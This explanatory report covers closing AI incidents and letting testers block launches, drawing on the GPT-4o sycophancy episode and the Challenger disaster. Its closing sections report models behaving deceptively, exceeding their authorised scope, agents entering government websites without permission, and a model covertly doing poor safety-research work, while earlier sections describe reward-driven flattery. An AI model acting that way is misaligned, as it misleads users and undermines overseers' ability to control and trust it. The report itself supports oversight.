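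Another advantage of a rollback is that engineers don't need to know the cause. The National Patient Safety Foundation likewise expects hospitals to make the situation safe at once and start investigating within 72 hours. Sometimes the narrow fix is all the product needs, as when one wrong server setting puts Thai characters into English replies.

However, fast repairs can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its crashed server in July 2026, it erased the message board that would have shown what its agents were doing. Engineers should save the faulty version, its prompts and its logs before replacing anything. They should also record any problems a temporary fix may be hiding, because someone will eventually want to remove the fix. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround without realising it was hiding a deeper bug.

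### A procedure for closing an incident

Stopping the harm and repairing its causes are separate jobs, and a developer shouldn't close an incident when it has done only the first. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Contain the harm and preserve the evidence.
2. List the contributing factors, including suspected ones, and match each to an action or to a recorded decision to accept the risk.
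3. Give each action one owner, a deadline and a measure of whether it worked.
4. Test the repair on variants that nobody used while designing it.
5. Define a recurrence, the result that would reopen the incident, and a date for review.
6. Test the next model, publish the results and then close the incident.

Several of these steps come from medicine. The National Patient Safety Foundation wants a named person to be responsible for each action, since a committee dilutes accountability. It also wants senior leaders to approve or reject each action and to explain any rejection in writing. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* distinguishes a process measure, which confirms that someone carried out the action, from an outcome measure, which shows whether it worked. Either satisfies the guidelines, but an AI developer should nearly always have an outcome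 measure, because it can easily test whether a fix worked.

As an example of the procedure, suppose a company sells schools a chatbot that teaches mathematics. After an update, teachers complain that the chatbot accepts wrong answers. Engineers give it 2,000 wrong answers and it accepts 12% of them, compared with 2% for the previous version. They save a copy of the new version, then contain the harm by restoring the previous version that evening.

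The update made three changes: a reward signal based on pupils' star ratings, a memory of each pupil's earlier sessions, and a line in the prompt asking the tutor to be encouraging. Only the reward requires retraining, so engineers can test all eight combinations with just two trained models. These are the shares of wrong answers accepted:

| | Neither memory nor new prompt | Memory only | New prompt only | Both |
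|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the star-rating reward | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| With the star-rating reward | 5% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

The company could honestly call the reward the main cause, since removing it alone brings the rate down from 12% to 4%. But that is still twice the old rate. The investigators therefore keep memory and the prompt on the list, and add the reasons why nobody caught the fault before it reached every school:

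| Contributing factor | Action | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils gave high ratings to a tutor that agreed with them | Stop using the ratings as a reward | The retrained model accepts no more than 3% of wrong answers |
| Memory told the tutor which pupils were easily discouraged | Have a calculator check each answer before the tutor replies | The rate is the same with memory on and off |
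| The prompt asked only for encouragement | Ask the tutor to praise effort and state errors plainly | The rate stays low, and pupils don't find the tutor harsh |
| Release tests contained only correct answers | Add wrong answers | The saved faulty version fails the new tests |
| Complaints took two weeks to reach engineers | Make one engineer responsible for reading them daily | A trial complaint arrives within a day |

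The calculator is the strongest of these actions because it works whether the tutor's tendency to agree comes from the reward, memory, the prompt or something nobody has thought of. But it can only check answers it can calculate. When colleagues who didn't work on the repair write new tests, the tutor accepts 2% of wrong numerical answers but 9% of faulty geometric proofs, so the incident stays open. Engineers then give the tutor more training on marked proofs. Because they have now seen the first set of tests, they use a fresh set, on which the tutor accepts 3% of faulty proofs.

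The company defines a recurrence as the tutor accepting wrong answers too often, for any reason. Each month it will check 2,000 wrong answers from real lessons and reopen the incident if the tutor accepts more than 4% of them. If the true rate stays at 3%, a monthly result will exceed 4% by chance less than 1% of the time. With a sample of only 200, that would happen about one month in seven, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

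*After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), ASHRM's advice for hospital risk managers, recommends a review meeting within 60 days of the investigators' final meeting. It also recommends checking that the changes have lasted 12 to 18 months. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period, so it should tie the review to the next model as well as to a date. The company runs all its tests on the next tutor, which accepts 3% of wrong answers and 3% of faulty proofs. It then publishes both tables, the failed test on proofs and the new results, and closes the incident, but continues the monthly checks.

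It could have closed the incident without working out how the three changes interacted, as long as it admitted this and the tests were good. Tests are less reassuring for failures that are rare and dangerous. If a model attacks outside companies in 1% of runs, it still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test runs without doing so (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). 300 clean runs are a good sign, but the developer should still keep the containment in place.

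### What the law requires

Neither European nor Californian law requires a developer to prove that its fix worked. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents and "possible corrective measures". It doesn't require them to identify a root cause. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to an outcome such as death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights law. Flattery alone would not qualify, but a death or serious illness that resulted from it could.

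For systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Ezell and colleagues noted that its third draft required the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis" without explaining how to conduct one. The final version, from July 2025, kept both requirements. Developers that follow it must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including inputs and failed safeguards. A developer that named one factor and ignored others it knew about would therefore not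 be following the Code, even though "root cause" is singular.

The Code requires a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final one within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Developers must state what they have done or plan to do in response, but the Code does not require test results from before and after the fix.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires much less. A developer of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language, and state whether it involved internal use of a model, but does not have to name a cause or a fix. The law covers events such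 as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so it almost certainly doesn't cover an episode like GPT-4o's flattery.

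## Blocking a launch on testers' judgement

Laws like these would not stop a developer from releasing a chatbot that flatters people, so whether to release one depends on the developer's own rules. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to change its rules so that expert testers' judgement could stop a launch even when the metrics looked good. A *launch block* is a rule or decision that stops a release until somebody has resolved a concern.

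Testers' judgement is useful for catching failures with several causes because testers react to the finished model. The invented chatbot failed only when three changes were combined, so each team's test of its own change passed. Someone who chats with the merged version encounters all three changes at once and doesn't need to know what they are. A tester's report that "It praised my terrible idea" is equally useful whether the praise comes from a reward signal, memory or both. Engineers can look for the cause later, while the old version stays in use.

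An automated test of the merged model has the same advantage, but only for behaviour that somebody thought to measure. People can notice other problems. In August 2025 users complained about Claude before Anthropic's evaluations showed a decline, and a good tester might have complained even earlier. But testers can't react to a feature that the developer adds after they finish, and a few days of testing show them little about how months of daily conversation might affect someone.

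### The decision to launch the GPT-4o update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers narrowed many candidates for the April 2025 update to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, then A/B tested these with some users. Users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing the version users liked best favoured flattery, which training had already favoured.

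Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off. It pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, and Altman announced that the update had improved the model's personality.

OpenAI describes the same choice in its second post. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. No launch test tracked sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered withholding the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched it because users liked it. It now calls this "the wrong call". Willison thought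 the biggest mistake in the episode was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

The two accounts differ on how much the testers said. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style. The employees who spoke to the newspaper describe a channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but mentioned only tone in its formal feedback.

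OpenAI's leaders needed a rule for acting on vague unease if that was all the testers had. But if the testers had named sycophancy, the leaders could have checked for it, and a few days of testing might have settled the question before the launch. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, work on tests for it was under way, and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

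### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block one. It committed to doing so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. A proxy measurement is an imperfect stand-in for something that is hard to measure directly, such as the number of compliments per reply as a proxy for flattery.

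In the post, OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight before any users received a model, and sometimes to add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a version early and comment on it. It said it would improve its evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its published rules. It would also announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

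On a cautious reading, OpenAI promised that testers' judgement can be enough to stop a launch, but didn't specify when it will be. It doesn't say how many testers must object, who decides, or whether an executive can overrule them. It also says it will weigh "both quantitative and qualitative signals", and its leaders could argue that they did this in April.

### How much an objection should count

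How often an objection should win depends on how reliable the testers and the A/B test are. Nobody has published these rates, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious flaw. Testers object to 60% of the flawed updates and 10% of the sound ones. The A/B test is positive for 90% of the flawed updates, since flaws such as flattery can please people, and for 95% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, this gives:

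| | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| All updates | 50 | 950 |
| Testers object | 30 | 95 |
| Testers object and the A/B test is positive | 27 | about 90 |

In the last row, the chance that an update is flawed is 27 out of about 117, or 23%. Without the A/B result it would be 30 out of 125, or 24%. The good A/B result lowers the chance of a flaw by only about one percentage point, because flawed updates pass the test nearly as often as sound ones. If OpenAI's tests were anything like this, the users' approval was almost no reason to discount what the testers had said.

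At a 23% chance of a flaw, most blocked updates would have been fine. Blocking all 117 prevents 27 flawed launches and delays about 90 sound ones. This is worthwhile if a flawed launch does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as delaying a sound update (90.25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.3). The calculation assumes that delaying a flawed update does no harm, since it should not have gone out anyway. If a developer counts those delays as harmful too, the ratio would need to be about 4.3.

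The harm should include what happens to users as well as to the company. It is greater when engineers can't roll back quickly, or at all. Altman gave this reason in 2025 for delaying a model that people would be able to download and keep. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

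The calculation assumes that, among flawed updates, testers are as likely to object to the ones users like as to the ones users dislike, and that the same holds among sound updates. That may be wrong, because flattery tends to please users and irritate testers. But the A/B test is positive so often that the assumption can't change the result much. However often testers' objections coincide with positive tests, these rates imply a 21% to 39% chance of a flaw.

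The testers' rate of false alarms matters far more. This table changes only that number:

| Share of sound updates that testers object to | Chance of a flaw after an objection and a positive A/B test | Blocking pays if harm exceeds the cost of delay by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 13% | 6.7 |
| 30% | 9% | 10 |

If testers object to nearly a third of a company's good updates, the company may be right to launch over many of their objections. It can't know whether its testers object that often unless it keeps records.

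### Challenger and the burden of proof

Leaders can also defeat a sound objection by demanding more proof than anyone could supply. This happened the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later questioned the engineers and managers who had argued by telephone about the launch.

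The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the rockets' joints. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C), and the coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He had inspected the rockets from the 53-degree flight and found jet-black grease between the seals, which meant gas had got past the first seal.

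When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more. He had no further data, though he and a colleague had been trying to get some since October. He was losing the argument because nobody had collected the numbers he needed. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position in April 2025, when they had no sycophancy score to point to.

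Thiokol at first recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation.

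Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them held. The engineers could show at most that failure had become more likely, and that should have been enough to stop the launch.

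The objection also failed to reach the people with the final say, because Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at NASA's Marshall centre, decided not to pass it on. His superiors didn't know, either, that earlier damage to the seals had led to a formal restriction on launches, or that a project manager had waived it for six flights in a row. The commission thought it highly unlikely that his superiors would have launched if they had known all the facts. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the launch using the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept a warning sign after it has repeatedly led to no harm.

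A chatbot update is usually much easier to reverse than a shuttle launch, so its developer can reasonably accept more risk. But in both cases, the burden of proof can shift to the people who want to delay. When OpenAI asked whether it should hold back an update "only" because of subjective flags, it treated launching as the default and left the testers to justify a delay.

### A rule that could work

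Boisjoly told the commission that managers have the right to hear an engineer's view and then decide otherwise. A good blocking rule can preserve that right. It should give testers the power to stop a launch for long enough to investigate, and make anyone who overrules them do so openly:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may object? | Any of about ten named testers who have used the exact version due for release; other staff can bring concerns to them |
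| What counts as an objection? | A written description of the behaviour, with examples that someone else can reproduce; a tester with only a bad feeling gets two days to look for examples |
| Who decides? | A reviewer whose pay and targets don't depend on usage or on the launch date |
| Who must prove what? | The tester shows that the behaviour occurs; the team that wants to launch shows that it is rare, harmless or fixed |
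| How does the objection end? | Engineers turn the examples into a test, and within ten working days the reviewer approves, limits or refuses the launch; without a decision, the block stays |
| What if an executive overrules the block? | The executive signs a dated record of the objection, the reasons for launching and the result that would show the decision was wrong |

Testers need to use the exact version that will launch, because developers keep changing a model until the last moment. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the model ended too soon, despite its impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believed that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, retesting the final version would have cleared up the outdated complaints.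 It would also have been a sensible precaution, because a late change can create a harmful combination that nobody has tested.

Turning an objection into a test is the most valuable part of the rule. Take the 117 invented updates that drew an objection but had a positive A/B test, 23% of which are flawed. Suppose engineers spend a few days writing a test for the reported behaviour, and it fails 80% of the flawed updates and 10% of the sound ones. An update that fails now has about a 70% chance of being flawed, and one that passes has about a 6% chance, close to the 5% for updates in general. Either result makes the launch decision much easier than it was at 23%.

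To test for a fault like flattery, engineers could collect a few dozen prompts like those in the testers' examples and show people the old and new replies side by side, without saying which is which. If people pick the new version as more flattering in 60 of 80 pairs, chance alone would very rarely produce that result. The reviewer should also set an absolute limit on flattery, because OpenAI's previous version, GG, was already sycophantic, and a candidate could have matched it and still flattered people too much.

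Some objections from testers should not block a launch. OpenAI's staff noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins before it shipped, and because the habit was harmless, an instruction to avoid them was a proportionate response. A reviewer could also release an update to a small share of users and roll it back if complaints pass a set limit. This makes sense for an irritating tone, but not for a model that might encourage someone's delusions, because even a small release could then do serious harm.

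The record of overrides should go to people above the executive who signs it, such as a board committee. Overriding the same concern a second time should require that committee's approval, so that overrides don't become routine, as waivers did for the shuttle's seals. Three months after each override, the developer should check whether the testers were right and record the result.

### Objections to the rule

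Testers may be enforcing their own taste. OpenAI admits that vibe checks involve "judgment and taste", and the complaints about HH's tone could have come from people who preferred a drier chatbot. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that weird models are common and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one. Testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. Blind comparisons help, because a tester who can't pick out the supposedly worse version has no grounds for objecting to it. It also helps to require testers to say which published rule the behaviour breaks or whom it might hurt.

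Testers can also prefer the worse model. Anthropic's staff, for example, found Mythos 5 more usable when it had been trained without exercises in respecting limits. Testers should therefore be able to stop a launch, but an update they love should still have to pass the evaluations.

False alarms are a more serious problem, because leaders who see many of them stop listening. By Lambert's estimate, OpenAI already checks hundreds of signals before a release. A few will look bad by chance in almost any update, so managers understandably learn to discount a lone warning. In the invented example, about 12% of updates draw an objection despite a positive A/B test. A company that makes five major updates a year would face roughly one such objection every 20 months, which seems bearable if most blocks last less than two weeks.

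A developer can't measure its testers' reliability from its launches alone. With five updates a year and a 5% rate of serious flaws, it would see one flawed update about every four years. It could instead mix saved faulty versions, such as HH, with sound ones and ask the testers to judge each. It should publish the results for the group and not rank individuals, since people who expect a penalty for a false alarm will keep quiet.

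Groupthink can make an objection seem better supported than it is, or keep people from raising it. In a shared Slack channel, one forceful tester can persuade nine others, and their ten objections then contain no more information than one. Suppose each of two testers objects to 40% of flawed updates and 10% of sound ones. One objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by 4, and two independent objections multiply them by 16. If the second tester just agrees with the first, the factor is still 4. The opposite happened at Thiokol, where about ten engineers attended the private discussion. None spoke in favour of launching, but by Boisjoly's account only he and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against it, and nobody polled the rest. Testers should write down their verdicts separately, before they see each other's views or the A/B results.

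Another difficulty is that testers are not typical users. They are experienced model designers who know OpenAI's rules thoroughly, and millions of people may reasonably want a warmer chatbot than they do. The complaints about GPT-5's coldness show that the risk of misjudging what users want is real. But people's immediate preferences are a poor way to judge flattery. Georgetown Law cites 2023 Anthropic research in which models trained to predict people's preferences often favoured convincingly written sycophantic answers.

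The better response is to widen the group of testers. OpenAI admitted that it had not been focusing on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A psychiatric nurse or a school counsellor might have recognised the danger of constant validation sooner than a model designer. An alpha phase would also help because volunteers can explain what bothers them instead of only clicking thumbs-down, though it would still expose them to any faults in the model.

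Commercial pressure may lead a company to override or weaken any rule. HH brought people back more often, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to launch it. Managers at Thiokol feared that NASA would stop using the company as its only booster supplier if they insisted on a delay, according to a teaching case from the Online Ethics Center. A reviewer without usage targets is some protection, but the company still employs the reviewer and can change the rule. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Publishing the rule and the number of overrides would at least let outsiders see if a company weakened the rule or often overrode it.

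### Whether anyone has used such a block

As of early December 2026, no developer has publicly reported stopping a launch over testers' objections when the metrics looked good. OpenAI has kept other parts of its promise by testing GPT-5 for sycophancy and announcing the later change that made the model warmer. In both cases, though, the public evidence was a measurement rather than a tester's judgement.

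The nearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding the model back over concerns its researchers had voiced (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

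This is a real change from the spring of 2025, when OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. But the researchers' doubts were supported by two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, says these covered whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions. OpenAI's promise was meant for the harder case where people object even though the numbers look good. If the researchers' unease came first and prompted the evaluations, the decision would closely resemble the procedure above, but the news reports don't establish the order.

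OpenAI also had reasons to look cautious that week, because it made the announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to speak at the company's developer conference. Still, a flagship release is a lot to give up just to make an impression. Ray reports that OpenAI had planned the launch for October. The company released the next Astra model in mid-November, when *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented it as the new choice for people's hardest projects. If GPT-6.2 was in effect the replacement, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra.

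OpenAI's other recent delays had different reasons. In August 2026 it slowed work on the first Astra model after internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. The postponement of a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT comes closer to a block on judgement. OpenAI put it off indefinitely in March 2026 after staff objected and advisers warned that it could become a "suicide coach". But its age checks were also making too many errors, and the company was moving away from consumer experiments.

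OpenAI has moved some checks earlier. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. It also reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Yet it was staff who noticed that Astra was covertly doing poor work on safety research, so people's observations are still needed alongside better evaluations.

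Developers may have blocked launches on testers' judgement without any case becoming public. When a block works, the flawed update never reaches anyone, so there is no failure to write a postmortem about. Without revealing anything about their models, developers could publish how many objections testers raised each year, how many launches were delayed as a result, how many objections an executive overruled, and how often the testers turned out to be right.
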